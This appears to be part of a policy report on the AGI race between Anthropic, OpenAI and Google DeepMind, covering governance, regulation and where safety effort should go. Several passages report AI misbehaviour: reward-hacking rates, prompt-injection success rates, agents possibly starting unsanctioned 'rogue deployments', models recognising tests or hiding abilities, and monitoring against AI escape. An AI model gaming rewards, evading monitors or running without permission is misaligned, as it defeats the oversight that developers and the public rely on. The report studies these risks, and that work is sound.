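Suppose training costs $40 billion and running each task costs $1. A company that sells 10 billion tasks has an average cost of $5 per task, while one that sells 40 billion has an average cost of $2. The larger company can undercut the smaller one, or charge the same price and spend the extra profit on its next model. One general-purpose model can also serve many industries, which spreads the fixed cost further.

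In *Beyond Monoliths*, Quirke, Oozeer and colleagues (2025) list scarce training data and competition for talent as further causes of concentration. They add that people tend to use one assistant for everything, so a specialised model can be better at its task and still fail to find customers. Several of them work at Martian, a company that directs users' questions to different models, so they have a commercial interest in this argument.

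High fixed costs don't have to produce a monopoly. Suppose the industry's revenue after running costs is $300 billion a year, and each company must spend $80 billion a year to stay at the frontier. Three companies with equal shares can cover their costs, but four can't. If the cost of staying at the frontier quadruples, the market can support two companies if this revenue triples and four if it grows fivefold. In practice, covering costs would be harder because competition pushes prices down.

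At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic's revenue was growing slightly faster than its compute spending in 2026, but OpenAI was still losing more than it earned. If revenue growth slowed while training costs kept rising, OpenAI would have the most trouble continuing to compete.

Governments could help keep several companies in the market by blocking mergers or stopping cloud companies from favouring their own models. Forethought also suggests requiring the leader to offer cheap access to models almost as good as its best. The leader might even have to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute used for its best model, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Selling weights would limit its lead, but would also give thieves more places to steal them from.

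Safety rules can push the other way by adding to fixed costs. Sacks makes this objection to Amodei's latest proposals, Ya Libnan reports.

### Who could overrule the chief executive?

| Developer | Who chooses the directors? | Who could overrule the person in charge? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Its Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses a majority, and the founders have most of the votes on the rest | The board, which the trust can reshape |
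| OpenAI | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation | The board, or the Foundation by replacing it |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders, with Larry Page and Sergey Brin holding just over half the votes | Alphabet's chief executive and board, and ultimately Page and Brin |

Anthropic's seven founders control a single "Class F" share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters. Public investors and other ordinary shareholders have the remaining 49.9%. Each founder still at the company has one vote on how to use the Class F share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. All seven are still there, so any four can direct it, and Dario and Daniela Amodei need the support of two others. Anthropic says that reducing AI's risks requires concentrating control and capital in fewer hands, bdnews24 (2026) reports. People make much the same argument for a single AGI project.

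The trust has no financial stake in Anthropic. It can elect and remove most of the directors but can't directly dismiss Dario Amodei, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. If the board refused to remove him, the trustees would have to replace directors first.

Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. The board does have a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were the chief executive of the drugmaker Novartis and a former White House official. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* says Daniela Amodei sits on the committee that handles board nominations, which Nasdaq rules allow because the trust controls the board.

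Once most of the founders have gone, their special share disappears and the trust holds the most power. Directors will then serve three-year terms, with about a third up for election each year. This would slow a hostile takeover, but could also delay the removal of a bad board.

The OpenAI Foundation has special voting rights that let it appoint and remove every director of the company, though it owned only about 26% of the shares after the restructuring of October 2025. Under agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, the Foundation's safety committee can halt a model's release. But at the time of the restructuring, the boards of the Foundation and the company had mostly the same members, including Altman, so the Foundation was not very independent of the company.

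OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, but nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and he was back within five days. Most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

Alphabet has no equivalent of Anthropic's trust or the OpenAI Foundation. Google's founders, Page and Brin, own shares that carry ten votes each, and together they can outvote all the other shareholders. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking Google for more independence, but the talks ended without a deal in 2021, according to The Wall Street Journal. If Alphabet wanted to release a model that Google DeepMind considered unsafe, DeepMind's leaders could object or resign but couldn't outvote Alphabet.

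Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI may have as much practical power as the formal overseers, because neither company can build AGI without its staff. That check will weaken as AI does more of the research. A chief executive who could replace most of the staff with AI would have much less to fear from a mass resignation.

### What can the Super Intelligence Force do?

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026. "Super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI. Besides Clayton, the force includes Federal Trade Commission chair Ferguson, the Pentagon's technology chief and the head of the government's personnel office. It reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says that it won't work as an AI research laboratory, so it isn't a national AGI project.

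The task force isn't a conventional regulator either. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and recommend what the government should do. The report would be due around 1 February 2027 if that period began with the announcement. The task force will also review how companies report hacks and other incidents, and suggest how agencies could respond better under their existing powers, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

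Those powers don't include a general right to stop a dangerous training run. Congress had passed no broad AI law when Trump announced the task force, according to KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). The task force could still have influence through its members. The Pentagon buys AI systems, the Federal Trade Commission enforces competition law, and intelligence agencies could help companies protect their model weights.

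Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* reports that a September executive order directed the administration to propose a federal definition of "super intelligence". If that definition included a test, a company could claim to be first by the government's standard instead of its own.

### What would nationalisation change?

In June 2026 Trump was open to partial public ownership of AI companies, telling reporters that "you make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). That October, the journalist Ackerman called for full public control in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026). R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) opposes state control and notes that almost every major technology has prompted similar demands.

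Full nationalisation looks unlikely. Buying Anthropic and OpenAI at their November valuations would cost at least $3 trillion. The government could seize them for less, but it would face lawsuits and strong political opposition. Belfield also points out that technology companies make up about a third of the value of America's main share index, so an attempt to take their AI profits could damage the whole stock market.

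A partial government stake in a company might not change who is first, because the same people would keep working with the same chips. A full takeover of one company could help or hurt it. The government could put the company's chip orders ahead of its rivals', which the Defense Production Act may already allow for government contracts. But strict security checks could exclude many foreign researchers, and others might leave if they lost their shares. The remaining private companies would be eager to hire them.

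If the government merged all three, they would no longer race each other to AGI. The merged project would compete with Meta, SpaceX and China's developers. It would have far more computing power than any of these rivals, but only if the government also took over Google's chips and the contracts under which OpenAI and Anthropic rent theirs. A reorganisation that halted progress for four months would use up roughly the whole American lead over China, so a government in a hurry would have good reason to leave the companies' teams in place and direct them through contracts.

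## Where should safety work go if three companies are the likeliest?

A safety method makes the first AGI safer only if the company that builds it uses the method. Nobody knows which company that will be, so a method that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would all use can be worth more than a better one that only one of them has.

Suppose, with invented effects, that a strong method halves the chance of the first AGI causing a disaster, but only Anthropic uses it. Metaculus forecasters gave Anthropic about a 26% chance of being first in June 2026, so on average the method cuts the risk by

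0.26 × 50% = 13%

A weaker method cuts the risk by only 20%, but all three companies use it. Their combined chance of being first was 81%, so the average cut is

0.81 × 20% ≈ 16%

The weaker method does more good, and it would do as much good as the strong one if it were only a third as effective. But this depends on rivals adopting it. If Anthropic is certain to use it and each rival has only a 50% chance of doing so, the average cut falls to about 11%. The two methods do equal good when each rival's chance of adopting the weaker one is just over 70%.

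The example also treats the three companies as equally dangerous. Suppose instead that the chance of disaster is 10% if Anthropic is first and 20% if OpenAI or Google DeepMind is. The strong method then removes 1.3 percentage points of risk and the shared one removes 2.7, because most of the danger is at the companies that don't use the strong method. Knowing which developers are the least careful would therefore help.

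### The AI Safety Index

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, published the fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index*. Seven outside experts graded nine AI developers in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. The institute averaged their grades on a scale where an A is worth 4.0 and a C is worth 2.0.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
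|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | B− | C | C |
| Safety frameworks | B− | C+ | C |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C− |
| Information sharing | B+ | B− | B− |
| Average score | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 |

Meta came fourth with a score of 1.32, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. Google DeepMind leads Meta by slightly more than it trails Anthropic, so the graders might worry more about a win by an outsider than about a win by any of the three.

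Anthropic did best in governance partly because it publishes its whistleblowing policy. The graders thought OpenAI tested for the widest range of risks. They couldn't tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could stop a release against executives' wishes. All three did badly on existential safety, where the graders found no explicit strategy for controlling systems that match or exceed human abilities. The graders also criticised all three for weakening earlier promises to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as voluntary safety rules eroding before governments have replaced them with anything durable.

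The grades have several weaknesses. The evidence stops at 3 June, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Most of it comes from what the companies publish, so a careful but secretive company would score badly. The graders had too little information to assess how well anyone protects model weights, although a theft could undo the leading company's other precautions. They also decided for themselves how much each indicator counted. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so nobody outside can tell whether the 0.38-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI reflects broad agreement or one harsh grader.

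Two of the indicators measure cooperation with the institute itself. One is whether a company answered the institute's survey, and the other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement organised by the institute that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company could reasonably reject that statement and still test its models well.

### Different ratings, different leaders

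eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores don't certify how safely a model behaves in use. The security company Gray Swan tests that more directly. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker, described in iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, puts models through 17 benchmarks.

OpenAI had the best result on reward hacking, where a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. GPT-6.2 Astra did this 0.8% of the time, compared with 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Flash is a cheaper model, though, and Google's flagship models may behave better. Google did best at resisting prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attackers succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attempts, and Anthropic's models did nearly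 as well.

Gray Swan says it funds these tests itself and controls the findings. But its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024, which is a reason for someone else to repeat the tests.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all ranked in the middle of the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic comparison. IBM, which is not considered a likely first builder of AGI, scored 95 out of 100. The average score fell from 58 to 40, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), but the researchers had also changed their criteria, so the fall may be smaller than it looks.

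None of these ratings can show how a company would treat an unreleased AGI if a rival were weeks behind. Test results may not even predict how the same model will behave later. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) says its analysis is limited partly because models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, may have hidden abilities, and may change suddenly as they get larger.

### What outsiders have seen inside

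Outside testers with access to internal models can fill some of these gaps. METR examined the best internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026, including their raw reasoning. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concludes that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made them very hard to stop.

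METR could publish without the companies' approval, but any of them could have left partway through without the public finding out. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so it doesn't rank them, even though it has some of the best access. Organisations that do rank them have to rely mostly on public evidence.

Anthropic has since given METR much more to examine. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, while Anthropic had concluded that they hadn't.

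A companion study drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were getting better at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had a year earlier, and that AI's help explained much of the change, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. The estimate matters because Anthropic's safety policy treats AI that has probably helped to double the pace of progress as a reason for extra caution.

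METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't check the assessment properly. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to verify. He defended them on the grounds that the details could show rivals how to go faster. Competition thus limits what the public can learn even from a company that lets evaluators in.

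Less is known about OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing finished only after its own staff had used the model widely for a period, which leaves the first weeks of internal use largely untested by outsiders. Its November agreement with four evaluators could fix that. Google DeepMind took part in METR's pilot, and Google promised outside evaluation in the White House accord, but the institute's graders found no formal audit of its safety work.

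### Ten people and 3% of the chips

The best use of a safety researcher's time depends on how careful the leading company is willing to be and how far ahead it is. In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) describes several cases, many of which he worked out with Ryan Greenblatt, his colleague at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research.

| Developer | What safety work can achieve |
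|---|---|
| Careful, with time to spare | Strong evidence that its AI has less than a 1% chance of escaping in the first year, and less than 5% even if it tries hard to get past the safeguards |
| Careful but in a great hurry | Some of the same precautions, carried out less thoroughly |
| In a hurry and not very concerned | Whatever a few worried employees can add without getting in anyone's way |

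Shlegeris thinks researchers spend too much time planning for a responsible developer with a big lead. He imagines a careless company where only ten people take the risk of misaligned AI seriously. They might have 3% of the company's computing power, and their colleagues would drop any precaution that made their own work harder. He still thinks ten thoughtful people could reduce the risk substantially.

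A commenter with experience at Google doubts this. He argues that in a large company, almost everything useful affects someone else's work. He estimates that ten people would get about 0.3% of the chips, or perhaps 1% if very well chosen. At OpenAI's size at the end of 2025, 3% would be about 52,000 H100-equivalents and 0.3% about 5,200. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra adds about 20% to the computing power a job needs. At that rate, 3% of the company's chips would be enough to monitor about 15% of its work, and 0.3% would be enough for 1.5%. The commenter does accept that the ten could check agents' records after the fact, which would disrupt few people.

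The size of the lead changes what everyone else should do. If one careless company is well ahead, Shlegeris suggests that responsible companies behind it should work on safety methods the leader can adopt, perhaps giving this priority over making their own models safer. If several companies are level and some are careless, worried staff at a careless company should concentrate on preventing a disaster there, while researchers elsewhere can do the work that benefits everyone.

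Late 2026 looked more like the second case, since the three companies were only weeks apart. That could change quickly if automating AI research widens the capability gap. A cheap method that already works on other companies' models would be useful in either case, so it is a safer choice than one designed around a single company's training process.

However, such methods are hard to share. Daniel Tan (2026) suspects that the leading companies have alignment work they can't publish because it would reveal how they train their models. If he is right, independent researchers have an advantage because they have fewer secrets to protect, though they also have less access to the models that matter. Companies could help by publishing the safety parts of their methods separately, or by letting an evaluator test a method at several companies.

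One group can evaluate all three companies, so evaluators don't have to guess which will build AGI first. METR wants regular outside assessments of internal AI use to become standard. But it depends on the companies for access and acknowledges leaving out some unflattering claims that it considered neither well supported nor central to its findings.

Laws could apply even to companies that refuse all voluntary help. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) goes furthest of these proposals. It argues that human extinction is unacceptably likely on the current path, so governance research should focus on giving humanity the ability to restrict dangerous AI, including by halting frontier development. This approach needs far more political support than ten employees do, but it would work whichever company was ahead.

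If the three companies stay close in the race to AGI, extra safety effort will probably do the most good if it goes toward inexpensive methods that any of them could use, and toward having at least a few people at each company who can implement them. Adding another specialist at the company with the most safety staff is likely to help less.

### Do safety staff give cover to a race?

Safety staff make a company look responsible, which helps it recruit, reassure governments and sell its models. Critics therefore object that these staff may add more danger by speeding up the race than their work removes.

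Anthropic is the hardest case because it has the strongest reputation for safety. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes an exchange between Amodei and Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode. Calvin's charges include that Anthropic signed $500 billion in computing deals, spent heavily on speeding up AI research, and ended its unconditional promise to pause. He also cites a comment after the White House accord that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei answered with decisions that had set the company back, such as delaying Mythos, filtering biology requests aggressively and supporting California's safety law, and Mowshowitz agrees that they did.

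Both lists can be accurate. Whether someone should work there depends on what would happen if they left. One researcher's departure is unlikely to slow a company that is weeks ahead of its rivals, and would leave fewer people to check its models. Shlegeris usually advises people against leaving a company with very few safety staff, but he makes an exception for Anthropic, where many others would do the same work.

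Leaving can still send a warning, although Shlegeris says most of the people he knows who left did so because the work was unpleasant or they expected to do better research elsewhere. A commenter disagrees and counts about six who publicly criticised OpenAI's attitude to risk when they left. A threat to quit by most of the staff is a stronger warning, as OpenAI's board found when it tried to dismiss Altman. The reply to the objection therefore applies better to people who can change what a company does than to those who mainly contribute to its reputation.

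### Laws that select large developers

Safety laws for frontier AI are meant to cover the few companies that could cause a catastrophe without burdening thousands of others. They do this mainly with thresholds for training compute, revenue or both.

| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue threshold |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million in the previous year, for the heavier duties |
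| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | More than 10^26 operations | More than $500 million |
| EU AI Act's rules on systemic risk, which began to apply in August 2025 | More than 10^25 operations | None |

Illinois's SB 315 also uses a $500 million revenue threshold. Anthropic earned that much in under three days in the summer of 2026. California counts affiliates' revenue toward its threshold, so Google DeepMind can't avoid the threshold by being a small part of Alphabet.

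Large developers in California must publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, and send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law leaves much of the framework's content to the company. If a framework lets a developer relax its safeguards because a rival has none, a developer that does so may still be following its framework. Calvin complains that the framework Anthropic wrote for legal compliance contains nothing binding about internal use.

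The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses a systemic risk. The developer must then test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can apply the same rules to a model below the threshold, for example because it has a very large number of users.

The revenue test keeps the American list of large developers short even as more models pass the compute thresholds each year. But it would leave out a dangerous company whose revenue was too low.

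Safe Superintelligence doesn't plan to sell products, so it could train a very powerful model and still avoid California's heavier duties. It could also fall outside the EU's rules, which apply to models that a company places on the European market. For the same reason, those rules might not cover an internal AGI at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind until the company used it in a product.

A more efficient training method would create another gap. If a model that takes 5 × 10^26 operations to train today needed only a tenth as many, it would fall below California's threshold but stay above the EU's. The EU also exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which could include a government's own AGI project.

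The American thresholds may not last. Anthropic shared with Congress a draft federal bill that would have overridden significant parts of state law. After the draft leaked, Calvin objected that the bill would make it extremely hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model. Mowshowitz found the draft stronger than an earlier Senate proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing no bill.
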